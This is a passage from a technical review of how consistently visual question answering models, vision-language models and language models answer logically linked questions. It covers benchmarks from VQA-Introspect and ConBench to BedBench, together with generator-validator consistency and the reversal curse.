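Nearly independent errors are a sign of incoherence, because a model that formed one view of the cup and used it for all three questions would tend to get them right or wrong together. BUTD often mixed right and wrong answers within a set. On the logical part, fully correct sets contribute 36.25 points to the average accuracy of 71.36%. The other 35 points must come from partly correct sets, so more than 35% of all sets are partly correct. The same calculation gives more than 33% for the commonsense part.

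Many of these mixed sets must contain contradictions, but not all do. A model that mistakes the white cup for a blue one could answer "blue" to the first question and "no" to the other two. Only one of the three answers would be correct, but they would not contradict each other.

### Perception questions behind reasoning questions

Selvaraju and colleagues asked whether a model that answers a hard question correctly also recognizes the things that make the answer correct. Their dataset, VQA-Introspect, divides VQA questions into two types. Perception questions require only counting or recognizing objects, properties, positions, text or simple activities. Reasoning questions also require background knowledge or inference.

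The distinction depends on whether a question requires prior knowledge, not on how difficult it is. Counting the round yellow objects to the right of the smallest square object is hard but requires only perception. "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?" is easier, but answering it requires knowing what a ripe banana looks like.

To find reasoning questions, Selvaraju and colleagues first filtered out obvious perception questions, such as those beginning with "How many", which left 18% of VQA. Crowd workers judged the remaining questions, and the researchers discarded questions when people disagreed too much on the answers. About 13% of VQA remained, and for each of these questions, three trained workers wrote the perception questions they considered necessary for answering it. This produced 238,641 sub-questions for 77,476 reasoning questions.

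Each pair of a main question and a sub-question has four possible outcomes. The table repeats the shares given earlier for the Pythia model and adds Selvaraju and colleagues' interpretation.

| Main question | Sub-question | Share of pairs | Interpretation by Selvaraju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50.05% | Fits with good reasoning |
| Right | Wrong | 19.73% | Probably a shortcut or a lucky guess |
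| Wrong | Right | 17.40% | Clear failure of reasoning |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.83% | Poor perception may explain the wrong main answer |

When Pythia answered the main question correctly, it got the sub-question wrong 28.27% of the time. In 9.02% of cases where it answered the main question correctly, it got all the sub-questions wrong. In an earlier version of the test by Selvaraju and colleagues, which used a smaller dataset and a Pythia model trained on the first version of VQA, these figures were 28.14% and 14.92%.

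Both mixed outcomes are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. A model with a right main answer and a wrong sub-answer may have used other evidence, as Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it could recognize a ripe banana by its black spots. Selvaraju and colleagues are more confident about a wrong main answer with a right sub-answer, because they had checked that the sub-questions provide enough information to answer the main question. However, they checked all the sub-questions together, while the table counts them one at a time. A model may get one sub-question right but still get the main question wrong because it got another sub-question wrong.

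### Which answer implies which

Treating "main right, sub wrong" as an inconsistency assumes that the main answer implies the sub-answer. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the reverse, whether the sub-answers imply the main answer. They showed workers the sub-questions and their answers, but no image, and asked them the main question. At least two of three workers got it right in 89.3% of cases, compared with 52% when workers saw neither the image nor the sub-questions. So the sub-answers are usually enough to infer the main answer. They considered it too hard to check whether the main answer implies the sub-answers, because workers would have to think of every other way to reach the main answer.

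In one of their own examples, the sub-questions for "Is this giraffe at the zoo?" include whether the giraffe is fenced in and whether the grass is shorter than three inches, both with the answer "yes". Short grass may be a clue that the giraffe is in a zoo, but being in a zoo doesn't imply that the grass is short. A model that recognizes the zoo but misjudges the grass has made a mistake without contradicting itself.

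Tascon-Morales and colleagues object that measures of this kind assume the same relation holds for every pair. They labeled 2,000 yes/no pairs from VQA-Introspect by hand to find out which relations hold. The examples in the table are pairs from their figures that fit each description.

| Label | Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ← | The sub-answer implies the main answer | 60% | The elephants are fenced in, so they are not wild |
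| ↔ | Each implies the other | 17% | The ground is damp, and the ground is wet |
| – | Neither implies the other | 12% | The meal is nutritious, and it is not high in calories |
| → | The main answer implies the sub-answer | 11% | The zebras are crossing a wide river, so they are in the water |

Tascon-Morales and colleagues don't state which question comes first in a labeled pair, but the main question comes first in their published examples, so ← should mean that the sub-answer implies the main answer. The workers' success at deriving main answers from sub-answers supports this reading.

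If it is right, the main answer implies the sub-answer in only 28% of pairs (11% + 17%), while the sub-answer implies the main answer in 77% (60% + 17%). The standard score is accuracy on sub-questions whose main question the model answered correctly, so it tests an implication in only about 28% of cases. In the other 72%, a model can get the main question right and the sub-question wrong without contradicting itself.

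The direction of the implication can also change with the answers, even when the questions are almost the same. Two pairs in the supplement by Tascon-Morales and colleagues ask whether a meal is vegan and whether there is meat. In one picture the meal is vegan, which implies that there is no meat. In the other there is meat, which implies that the meal is not vegan. The reverse doesn't hold in either case, because a meal without meat may contain cheese. So we can't label a pair of questions once and apply that label to every image.

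For most pairs, the outcome that reveals a contradiction is a wrong main answer with a right sub-answer. A model that says the elephants are fenced in and also says they are wild contradicts itself. A model that says they aren't wild but fails to notice the fence does not. Applying the hand-labeled shares to Pythia's results gives a rough estimate of how often it contradicted itself:

0.28 × 19.73% + 0.77 × 17.40% = 5.5% + 13.4% = 18.9% of pairs.

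This is close to the 19.73% of pairs that the standard reading would count as inconsistent, but only the first 5.5 points belong to both counts. The estimate assumes that the relation between two questions doesn't affect how often Pythia gets them right, and that the labels for yes/no pairs also hold for open questions, so the exact figure isn't reliable. Still, the estimate suggests that an average can look reasonable even when the score is wrong about which pairs are inconsistent.

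Tascon-Morales and colleagues then trained a language model to label the remaining yes/no pairs. The released dataset, *VQA-Introspect with Logical Relations* (2023), contains these predicted relations and 209,967 sub-questions. The language model labeled 78.67% of test pairs correctly, so roughly one predicted label in five is probably wrong.

### Sub-questions computed from programs

Researchers can control the direction of the implication by generating sub-questions from a formal program. *Maintaining Reasoning Consistency in Compositional Visual Question Answering* does this for GQA. Its dataset, GQA-Sub, uses the information a question often gives about the picture. For example, asking which animal is watching "the black television above the DVD player" makes sense only if the picture shows a DVD player with a black television above it. The method turns these facts into sub-questions,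 such as "Is there a DVD player?" and "What color is the television above the DVD player?". Their answers follow from the wording of the main question, whichever animal is watching.

This avoids the problem with the short grass. It also avoids the paraphrases that make up part of GQA's own lists of entailed questions. Those lists vary greatly in length. One has a single question, while another has 27, most of them nearly identical. But the method can still include a sub-question that the main question doesn't settle, such as "Do you see a giraffe?" for a question about a man and a dog.

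GQA-Sub has 351,272 sub-questions for training and 45,043 for validation. Its main score, RC(k), measures how often a model that answers a main question correctly also answers all of its sub-questions correctly, counting only main questions with at least k sub-questions. The three existing models tested scored between 56% and 59% on RC(1) and about 34% to 35% on RC(3).

The models are MAC; LCGN, which passes information between objects in a picture; and MMN, which assembles a chain of modules for each question. The last column below shows the chance of getting all three sub-questions right if errors were independent.

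| Model | Accuracy on sub-questions | RC(3) | Three independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-only baseline | 41.16% | 7.31% | 7.0% |
| Visual-only baseline | 53.97% | 16.26% | 15.7% |
| MAC | 62.63% | 33.96% | 24.6% |
| LCGN | 63.74% | 35.09% | 25.9% |
| MMN | 64.46% | 33.96% | 26.8% |

The two baselines score almost exactly what they would if their errors were independent. The three full models score 7 to 9 points higher than independent errors would give, so their correct main answers come with more correct sub-answers than chance would produce. The true gap is larger, because some main questions have more than three sub-questions, which lowers the score expected from independent errors. But part of the gap must come from easy pictures, where models get most questions right anyway.

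### Question graphs for video

*Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (Gandhi, Gul and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to video. Its dataset, AGQA-Decomp, builds on AGQA, a benchmark that generates questions about videos from scene graphs, much as GQA does for photographs. AGQA-Decomp repeatedly splits each question into simpler ones until only basic questions remain. For example, "What is the first object that the person is touching?" leads to "What is the person touching?", which leads to "Does a person exist?" and "Is the person touching something?".

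The result is a graph that links each parent question to its sub-questions. The dataset has 2.3 million graphs for 9,600 videos, with an average of 11.49 sub-questions per graph and 4.55 million sub-questions in total.

Gandhi and colleagues derive many of the answers by rule, and the implication again runs only one way. If the person is touching something, a person exists, so a "yes" to the main question implies a "yes" to its sub-questions. A "no" leaves the sub-questions unanswered, because the person may be there and touching nothing, or may not be there at all. To fill in the missing answers, they had crowd workers list all the objects in a sample of the videos.

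They tested three video models, HCRN, HME and PSAC, and compared each model's accuracy on parent questions when it had answered all the immediate sub-questions correctly with its accuracy when it had got at least one wrong. If a model's answers to parent questions and sub-questions were unconnected, the two accuracies would be about equal. A third score, internal consistency, measures whether the model's answers follow the rules, whether or not they are correct.

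| Model | Parent accuracy, all sub-questions right | Parent accuracy, at least one wrong | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRN | 74.59% | 46.22% | 47.62% |
| HME | 49.28% | 25.29% | 54.31% |
| PSAC | 60.97% | 36.68% | 48.30% |

All three models did 24 to 28 points better on a parent question when they got its sub-questions right. This looks like a much stronger connection than Pythia's, but a model can also produce it by habitually giving the same answer. On questions about whether a relation exists, such as "Is the person holding something?", HME got 99.11% right when the answer was "no" and only 3.29% when it was "yes". A model with this bias gets both a parent question and its sub-questions right whenever all the answers are "no".

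The connection disappears for some types of question. When HCRN had made a mistake on a sub-question, it was 4 points more accurate at checking whether two things are the same. Internal consistency was lowest for questions that offer a choice, such as whether the doorway or the book was the first object the person was in front of. A model that chooses the doorway should answer "yes" for the doorway and "no" for the book when asked about each separately. The three models' answers passed such checks 5.75%, 0.65% and 12.18% of the time. These scores may be so low because a model that gives both objects the same answer contradicts its choice, whichever object it picked.

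Errors in the dataset affect the first two scores more than the third. Three crowd workers checked each question in a sample, and the majority accepted 84.36% of the answers. If the errors were independent, only about one in eight graphs with twelve questions would have no errors. Internal consistency doesn't use the dataset's answers, so it depends only on whether the rules are valid.

But within each model's results, internal consistency was negatively correlated with accuracy across graphs (−0.21 for HCRN, −0.42 for PSAC and −0.53 for HME). Gandhi and colleagues attribute the figure for HME to its bias toward "no". Most of the rules apply only when a model answers "yes" to the parent question, and they require a "yes" to its sub-questions. A model that answers "no" to the parent can therefore also answer "no" when asked whether the person, the phone and the doorway exist, without breaking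 these rules.

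## What current vision-language models do

Researchers trained nearly all the models discussed so far for a single task, often on the same dataset they used for testing. Vision-language models can answer questions about almost any picture without such training. They also accept the same question in many forms, such as yes-or-no, multiple-choice or open-ended. The newest models with published results on linked questions seem to be OpenAI's GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in a test from November 2026, but most of the evidence comes from models released between 2023 and early 2026.

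### One question in several forms

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced ConBench, an early test of this kind, in *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*. In one of their examples, LLaVA-7B described a picture as showing a man in a dinosaur costume. When they asked it whether a human was playing the dinosaur, it answered "No, they are dinosaurs".

ConBench has 1,000 images from four existing benchmarks. For each image, a model answers a true/false question, a multiple-choice question and a short open question about the same fact, and writes a description of the image. GPT-4 and an earlier GPT model helped write the question types missing from the original benchmarks, and people reviewed these new questions.

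Accuracy fell as the range of possible answers grew. GPT-4o (2024) answered 89.2% of simple perception questions correctly when they were posed as true/false, 79.4% as multiple choice and 61.7% as short answer. Guessing explains part of the drop. If GPT-4o guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer, it could answer about 78% of the true/false questions and 73% of the multiple-choice ones without guessing. A gap of 11 to 17 points remains between recognizing an answer and producing one. Strict scoring may account for some of that gap, because a short answer must match the expected one character for character, so a correct synonym can count as wrong.

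Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's short answer and multiple-choice answer shared the same mistake in at most 0.5% of cases. They take this as a sign that models have no stable interpretation of the pictures they misread. But the multiple-choice format makes such matches unlikely, because a model that reads a price of $7 as $1 can repeat its mistake only if $1 is one of the options.

In May 2026, Gu and colleagues tested 11 open models with VL-LCM, the metric described earlier that compares multiple-choice answers with yes/no answers about each option. They also report how often a model accepts the right option and rejects all the others when shown each one alone. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy and then the score on this joint yes/no test. In NegBench, models choose the description that fits a picture, and many of the options mention things that are absent. The NegBench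 figures are for COCO photographs.

| Model | NegBench (COCO) | ConBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.0-8B (2024) | 48.8% / 45.6% | 64.5% / 28.1% | 45.5% / 15.7% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B (2024) | 91.2% / 48.3% | 72.1% / 21.8% | 50.7% / 18.0% |
| InternVL-3.0-8B (2025) | 93.2% / 54.1% | 71.5% / 44.2% | 55.4% / 12.5% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B (2025) | 84.3% / 53.5% | 74.5% / 18.8% | 57.7% / 26.5% |
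| Qwen2.0-VL-7B (2024) | 69.7% / 20.9% | 71.8% / 16.6% | 52.5% / 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 81.7% / 51.5% | 73.5% / 39.2% | 54.1% / 14.5% |
| Qwen3.0-VL-8B (2025) | 77.5% / 45.5% | 76.5% / 21.4% | 54.9% / 22.9% |
| Gemma-3.0-12B (2025) | 72.0% / 42.1% | 70.8% / 46.2% | 51.4% / 10.6% |
| Random guessing, four options | 25% / 6.3% | 25% / 6.3% | 25% / 6.3% |

The joint test is hard because it requires several correct answers. InternVL-3.0 scores about 54% on NegBench and 12.5% on MMMU. With four options and independent errors, those scores correspond to getting 86% and 59% of the yes/no questions right, and the second is not far above guessing. The cut-off is slightly lenient, though. A model passes if the geometric mean of its two probabilities is above 0.5, so it can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the right option and 0.65 for a wrong one and still pass.

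Newer model versions got better at choosing between options but not much better at judging each one. From InternVL-2.0 to 2.5, multiple-choice accuracy on NegBench rose by 42 points, while the joint score rose by less than 3. On ConBench, multiple-choice accuracy mostly rose with each new version of the InternVL and Qwen models, but the joint scores of both went up and down.

A model can fail the joint test without contradicting itself. Suppose it gives one option a 40% chance of being right and three others 20% each. It should choose the first option in a multiple-choice test but answer "no" when asked about any option alone, since each is more likely wrong than right. Gu and colleagues call a set of answers that accepts no option an abstention. Accepting two or more options is harder to justify when only one can be right, and they found this was common on ConBench and MMMU.

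One multiple-choice question in MMMU asks for the future value of an annuity and offers $126,827, $223,248, $36,216 and $4,058. A model can choose $36,216 from a rough estimate because the other figures are far off. If it is shown only $36,216 and asked whether that is right, it has to do the calculation.

The VL-LCM metric correlates well with multiple-choice accuracy on the easier tests but not on the harder ones. Across the 11 models, the correlation was 0.83 on the COCO part of NegBench and 0.92 on another part, but only 0.55 on ConBench and about as low on MMMU. On ConBench, Qwen3.0-VL-8B ranked first in accuracy but fifth in VL-LCM, while Gemma-3.0-12B ranked seventh in accuracy but first in VL-LCM. VL-LCM would therefore be a poor way to pick the most accurate model for a hard task.

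Consistency may be more useful for deciding which answers to trust. Gu and colleagues selected answers for which both the multiple-choice probability and the joint yes/no score were above 0.5. When a model's average VL-LCM was above 0.3, over 80% of the selected answers were correct in most cases.

They also used NaturalBench, which pairs two similar images with two questions so that each question has a different answer for each image. This tests whether answers change with the picture, not whether one answer implies another. InternVL-3.0-8B answered 79.8% of individual questions correctly, but got all four in a group right only 36.2% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten all four right 40.6% of the time, so its correct answers fell in the same groups less often than expected by chance. This is probably because the model sometimes gives the same answer for both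 images, which always makes one answer right and the other wrong.

### ConVBench: two questions about one picture

ConVBench, the July 2026 benchmark from *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, has 1,372 questions about 686 images. The questions cover actions, counting, spatial relations, causes and intentions, common sense, and time. Most of the images come from COCO. To find difficult images, the researchers searched captions for words such as "clock" and "mirror", because mirrors can make people hard to count. For spatial questions, they kept only images with at least five objects.

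A vision-language model then wrote the questions, using the image, its captions and the positions of the objects. It usually produced a direct yes/no question and an indirect one with two options. The commonsense pairs instead started from questions in an existing dataset. Human annotators checked every pair against its image, corrected the flawed ones and discarded any they couldn't fix.

The paper calls the two questions logically equivalent, but its instructions to the question-writing model are looser. The second answer must follow from the first, but should be hard to work out from it without the image. Since the link between the answers can depend on the image, a tested model that gets only one question right has made a mistake, but has not necessarily contradicted itself.

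In one pair of questions, the first is "Are there more people on the sidewalk than cars on the road?" and the second is whether the number of people is greater or less than the number of cars. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" to the first and "greater" to the second. These answers contradict each other only if both questions are about the same people, and someone crossing the road would count only in the second.

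The table shows results averaged over the six categories. The last column gives the agreement expected if errors were independent. It is a range because the paper doesn't report accuracy on each question separately.

| Model | Both right or both wrong | Both right | Only one right | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 76.76% | 71.04% | 23.24% | 69–71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 74.99% | 70.76% | 25.01% | 69–72% |
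| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 71.17% | 59.13% | 28.83% | 57–61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 53.32% | 32.75% | 46.68% | 40–51% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny (2024) | 62.08% | 4.38% | 37.92% | 57–64% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) | 27.35% | 3.73% | 72.65% | 26–52% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4.1 gave consistent answers most often, but mainly because it was usually right. Its consistency was only 5 to 8 points higher than it would be if its errors were independent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the difference was 10 to 14 points, so its answers were more strongly correlated even though it made more mistakes. As with the older models, some of this correlation must arise because some images are harder than others.

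Qwen2.5-VL-7B did only slightly better than a model that guesses on both questions. On the spatial pairs it did worse than guessing, with 41.75% agreement and both answers right in 11.65% of pairs.

DeepSeek-VL2-tiny's high agreement comes from pairs on which both answers were wrong. It got both questions right on only 4.38% of pairs, and on less than 1% in every category except commonsense. Random guessing would get both right on about a quarter of pairs, which suggests a problem other than poor vision. LLaVA-1.6-7B got exactly one of the two questions right on 67% of causal pairs and never got both right. The simplest explanation is that these models always fail one type of question, perhaps because they don't name an option in the expected form. If a model always fails the indirect question, its "consistency" is just its error rate on the direct one, so getting more yes/no questions wrong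 would raise its score.

### BedBench: counting colors and using the counts

When a model gets one of two linked questions wrong, it may have misread the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly but not used what it saw. BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, can separate these cases. A program builds objects out of 10 to 15 colored cubes and shows each object from two opposite sides. In separate questions, a model has to report the number of cubes of each color and three facts that follow from those counts: the most common color or colors, the number of different colors and the total number of cubes.

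People count the blocks of each color far more accurately than the models do. Of 30 volunteers who each answered one counting question, 28 (93.3%) got every count right. The best of 16 models, Gemma4-31B (2026), got every count right for 7.2% of objects. Across the 12 open models, about a third of the counts for colors present in the object were right. These models overcounted far more often than they undercounted, possibly because they count blocks twice when both views show them.

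BedBench's creators then compared each direct answer with what the model's own counts implied, whether or not those counts were correct. To estimate agreement by chance, they shuffled the direct answers between objects. Without step-by-step reasoning, the 12 open models produced these averages:

| Direct question | Agreement with the model's own counts | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which colors are most common? | 21.6% | 2.4% |
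| How many colors are there? | 32.1% | 16.8% |
| How many blocks are there? | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The last row means the models don't find the total by adding up the counts they would report. Their direct answers were right for 31.8% of objects, while the sums of their counts were right for only 3.8%. They must estimate the total in some other, more accurate way.

Four leading models released in 2025 and 2026 (GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) were more consistent but still often gave conflicting answers. With reasoning switched on, their answers about the most common colors matched their own counts for 39.0% of objects, and their answers about the number of colors matched for 65.8%. Reasoning raised the open models' agreement on the number of colors from 32.1% to 55.1% but made almost no difference for the most common colors, where agreement was 21.9%.

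These figures look worse than they are for two reasons. The objects average about eight colors and eleven blocks, so several colors often tie for most common, and a model must name all of them to match. We should also expect disagreement from a model that counts badly, because it may misread the picture differently each time.

BedBench addresses the second problem with an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B (2026) to count colors, using 800 new objects. The training changed only the language part of the model, not the part that processes images. On the 100 test objects, the share of fully correct counts rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. The most common colors follow directly from the counts, so the model should have been able to name them for at least 68.6% of the objects, but it named them correctly for only 35.0%.

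They then removed the images and gave the model its own counts as text. The right-hand column covers only cases where those counts were correct.

| What the model saw | Most common colors right, all objects | Where its counts were right |
|---|---|---|
| The images | 35.0% | 40.8% |
| Its own counts as text | 74.2% | 99.4% |

The model can evidently count the colors in a picture and find the highest number in a list, but it doesn't reliably combine these steps when a question calls for both. If it had counted the blocks before naming the most common colors, the two figures in the right-hand column would have been close. Asking for the counts first and the most common colors second would have roughly doubled its accuracy.

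The picture itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. BedBench also reports results from a probe, a small model trained to read a fact from another model's internal signals. The probe used the signals that pass from the image-processing part of the original Qwen3.5-27B to its language part. It recovered all the color counts for 65.0% of objects, compared with 3.0% for the model's own answers. Most of the information was therefore present before fine-tuning, but the language part failed to use it. However, a probe can't show that the model had a way to access that information.

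The three-dimensional view still made counting harder. When the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles, the original model counted them all correctly for 52.4% of objects. Most of its remaining mistakes came from calling one gold block yellow.

The fine-tuning result comes from one model that answered questions about artificial objects without step-by-step reasoning. A reasoning model could in principle write down the counts before answering.

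### The same relation from the other side

Spatial relations are a simpler test because reversing them takes no counting. If F is in front of K, then K is behind F. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tests models that write out their reasoning before answering. After the models had written down a relation correctly, they got 2.4% of questions wrong when the question repeated that relation and 29.5% wrong when the question reversed it. InternVL3-8B (2025) got 46.5% of the reversed questions wrong.

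In a more controlled version, the researchers edited the true statement "F is in front of K" into the reasoning of Molmo-7B-D, an open model from 2024. The model then correctly answered 99.0% of questions that repeated the statement and 96.3% of questions that negated it, but only 17.1% of reversed questions such as "Is K behind F?", far below the 50% expected from guessing. In BedBench, the fine-tuned model did almost perfectly once it had the facts as text. Molmo failed even with the fact in its reasoning, so for this kind of implication the problem was the inference itself.

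Other tests suggest that models often ignore changes in wording that reverse a spatial relation. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examined mistakes that Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 models made about left and right or up and down. In 64% to 93% of these mistakes, the model gave the same relation whichever object the question was about. A model that says the cup is left of the plate and the plate is left of the cup contradicts itself, whatever the picture shows. *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025) swapped "left" for "right" in statements about pictures and found that models trained to follow instructions rarely changed their verdict. Simpler models that only score how well a text matches an image changed theirs much more often.

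Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *Seeking in Space*. They place a model at one spot in photographs of a real room and let it move from view to view before it answers several questions. The answers to some of these questions constrain each other. In 84 cases, the model estimates two distances and says which is larger. In another 53, it is asked to imagine standing at one object and facing another, then standing at the second and facing the first. Something on the left from the first position is on the right from the second, so left and right should swap between the two answers.

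The table shows how often the answers broke these constraints, counting only cases where the model answered every question involved. In the last column, the model received views from the shortest route past all the relevant objects instead of exploring on its own.

| Model (all 2026) | Distances, own exploration | Mirrored views, own exploration | Mirrored views, best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 15.1% | 3.8% |
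| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.3% | 23.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.9% | 36.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 18.4% | 1.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.0% | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 30.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% | 33.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.7% | 91.1% | 55.8% |

The strongest models were almost always consistent when they had seen the right views. GPT-6.1 Sol broke one of the 53 mirrored constraints and Claude Opus 5.5 broke two, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases. GPT-6.1 Terra's rate in the middle column is low partly because it declined to answer about 40% of the answerable questions when exploring for itself.

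Random answers would break 75% of the mirrored constraints. Qwen3.6-27B broke 91.1% of them, which is consistent with the model tending to give the same direction from both positions.

Liu and colleagues describe inconsistency as a symptom of error, because no model broke a constraint when all its answers were right. Correct answers can't contradict each other, so it is more informative to compare a model's inconsistency with the rate expected if its errors were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 got 72.0% of the perspective questions right when it explored for itself. If its mistakes on the two mirrored questions had been unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, it would have broken about 46% of the constraints. It broke 15.1%, so its answers were connected much more closely than those of the older models.

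Answering all the questions about a room in a single reply probably helped the models in this test stay consistent, because a model that has just written down two distances can compare the numbers without looking at the room again. BedBench, like Ribeiro and colleagues in 2019, poses each question separately, so a model has no earlier answer to use.

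## Language models asked to confirm or reverse their own answers

Researchers can ask a language model whether the answer it just gave is right, which requires no scene graphs, grammar rules or list of opposites. A model that answers "15" to "What is 7 + 8?" should also accept that 7 + 8 = 15. In September 2023, ChatGPT gave the right sum and then answered "False" when asked whether it was true. Implied questions can also reverse a fact. If a model can name a man's mother, it should be able to name that woman's son.

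### Confirming an answer

Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, call the request for an answer the generator query and the request to check that answer the validator query. Generator-validator consistency is the share of cases in which the model's two responses agree.

If the check were always "Is this answer right?", a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues prevent this in two ways. In some tasks, they randomly ask the model for either a right answer or a wrong one. The model is consistent if it later accepts an answer it gave as right or rejects one it gave as wrong. In the other tasks, the model chooses between two texts shown in random order. In both kinds of task, a model that gives the same response at every check scores about 50%.

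The table shows the rates from June 2023. The first three models are from OpenAI, and Alpaca-30B is an open model.

| First request | Check | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a right or wrong answer to a sum | Is it right? | 75.6% | 67.7% | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| Change one number in an equation to reach a new total, or to miss it | Does the equation hold? | 62.0% | 66.0% | 60.0% | 50.2% |
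| Write as a persona who disagrees with the set topic | Which persona wrote this? | 52.0% | 79.6% | 68.0% | 49.0% |
| Give a right and a misleading answer to a trivia question | Which is right? | 95.3% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 79.9% |
| Rewrite a sentence in a given style | Which version has more of that style? | 94.3% | 92.6% | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Reply harmlessly or harmfully to a harmful question | Is the reply harmful? | – | – | – | 51.6% |
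| Average | | 75.8% | 79.1% | 77.0% | 59.9% |

The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they gave the same stock reply to all of them. GPT-4 averaged 75.8%, which a model would score if it reliably recognized its own answer about half the time and guessed the rest of the time.

Sums and trivia are the tasks closest to ordinary question answering, and GPT-4 did 20 points better on trivia than on sums. The form of the check may explain part of this gap, since on trivia the model only has to choose between its own two answers, while on sums it has to judge a single answer. The vision-language models in the previous section were also much better at choosing between options than at judging each one alone.

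Many of the disagreements in the equation task probably occur because the model correctly rejects its own failed attempt. In one problem, the model must change 4 · 19 + 3 · 11 = 109 so that the total is 52, which it can do by replacing the first 4 with a 1. If the model offers 4 · 7 + 3 · 11 = 52 and then rejects it, the two responses count as inconsistent, but the rejection is correct because the left side equals 61.

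Alpaca-30B's results fit this explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 44.1% of these problems and judged 97.0% of equations correctly, and its consistency was 71.2%. If it always succeeded when asked for a wrong equation, and judged its own equations as well as others, its consistency should be

½ · (0.441 · 0.970 + 0.559 · 0.030) + ½ · 0.970 = 70.7%.

That is almost exactly the observed rate. The model was simply much better at checking than at solving.

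Consistency can also rise without many more right answers. Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-30B further on responses that had passed the check, which raised its average consistency from 65.1% (including the gains from step-by-step reasoning) to 94.1%. On the equation task, consistency reached 97.0%, but the model solved only 47.5% of the problems. This is probably partly because the check tests whether the equation holds, not whether the model followed the instruction to change only one number.

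### A stricter measure and the state of the gap

A yes/no check ignores how confident the model was in either response. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compare two scores for every candidate answer, including ones the model would be unlikely to give. If p is the probability of producing the answer's first token (a word or part of one), the scores are

generator score = log( p / (1 − p) )

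validator score = log( P(yes) / P(no) ).

Rodriguez and colleagues measure the correlation between the two scores across all questions and answers. This correlation can be high just because both scores separate right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers also calculate it among right answers alone. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from 2024, the correlation on a test of word categories was 0.76 over all answers and 0.55 among the right ones. On trivia, where the dataset has only right answers, it was 0.19.

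A low correlation doesn't always mean that a model contradicts itself. Gemma-2-2B judged it true that a poodle is a mammal, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a completion of "A poodle is a kind of". These responses lower the correlation but are compatible, since "dog" is also correct and more natural. The model's responses about olives also lower the correlation, and they are harder to reconcile. "Fruit" was the most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of", yet the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

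RankAlign, also a training method, teaches the model to rank answers in the same order when checking them as when producing them. It raised the correlation by an average of 0.32 across three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how often acceptance matches the correct label, where an answer counts as accepted if its first token is among the model's 100 most likely next tokens.

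| Task | Correlation among right answers | Answers classified correctly by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Word categories | 0.55 → 0.88 | 83.7% → 83.8% |
| Synonyms in context | 0.33 → 0.68 | 77.7% → 51.1% |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 → 0.60 | 99.3% → 94.8% |
| Trivia | 0.19 → 0.57 | 88.6% → 44.5% |

On trivia, the trained model also accepted fewer right answers when asked to check them (39.8%, down from 63.7%). It had become more consistent partly by getting worse at both tasks. The two Llama models kept most of their ability to answer trivia questions and predict the last word of a passage correctly.

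These results don't show that the gap has closed. The only rates here for large models date from June 2023, and RankAlign narrowed the gap in small models without closing it. Neither study measured how often a leading 2026 model rejects its own answers.

### Reversing a fact learned in training

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model can learn a fact stated in one order but be unable to produce it in the reverse order. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for 30 of the people and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

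*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions and the researchers paired them at random, so the tested model couldn't have already learned the answers. It also notes that each description refers to only one person. The reversal requires this, since "Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that any given director is Daphne.

The table shows accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model. The last column comes from a separate test in which the prompt contained the fact and three worked examples of reversing a fact.

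| Order in the statement | Question in the same order | Reversed question | Reversed, fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

The model had not learned even a weak link in the reverse direction. Across 12 training runs with four sizes of GPT-3, the probability of the right name was not detectably higher than that of a random name. Adding training examples about other people, with their facts in both orders, didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset with 100 facts and 100 wordings of each.

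Berglund and colleagues also trained Llama-1 models on instructions for answering particular questions. The models later answered over 80% of the questions correctly when the instructions gave the question before the answer, but fewer than 7% when the answer came first.

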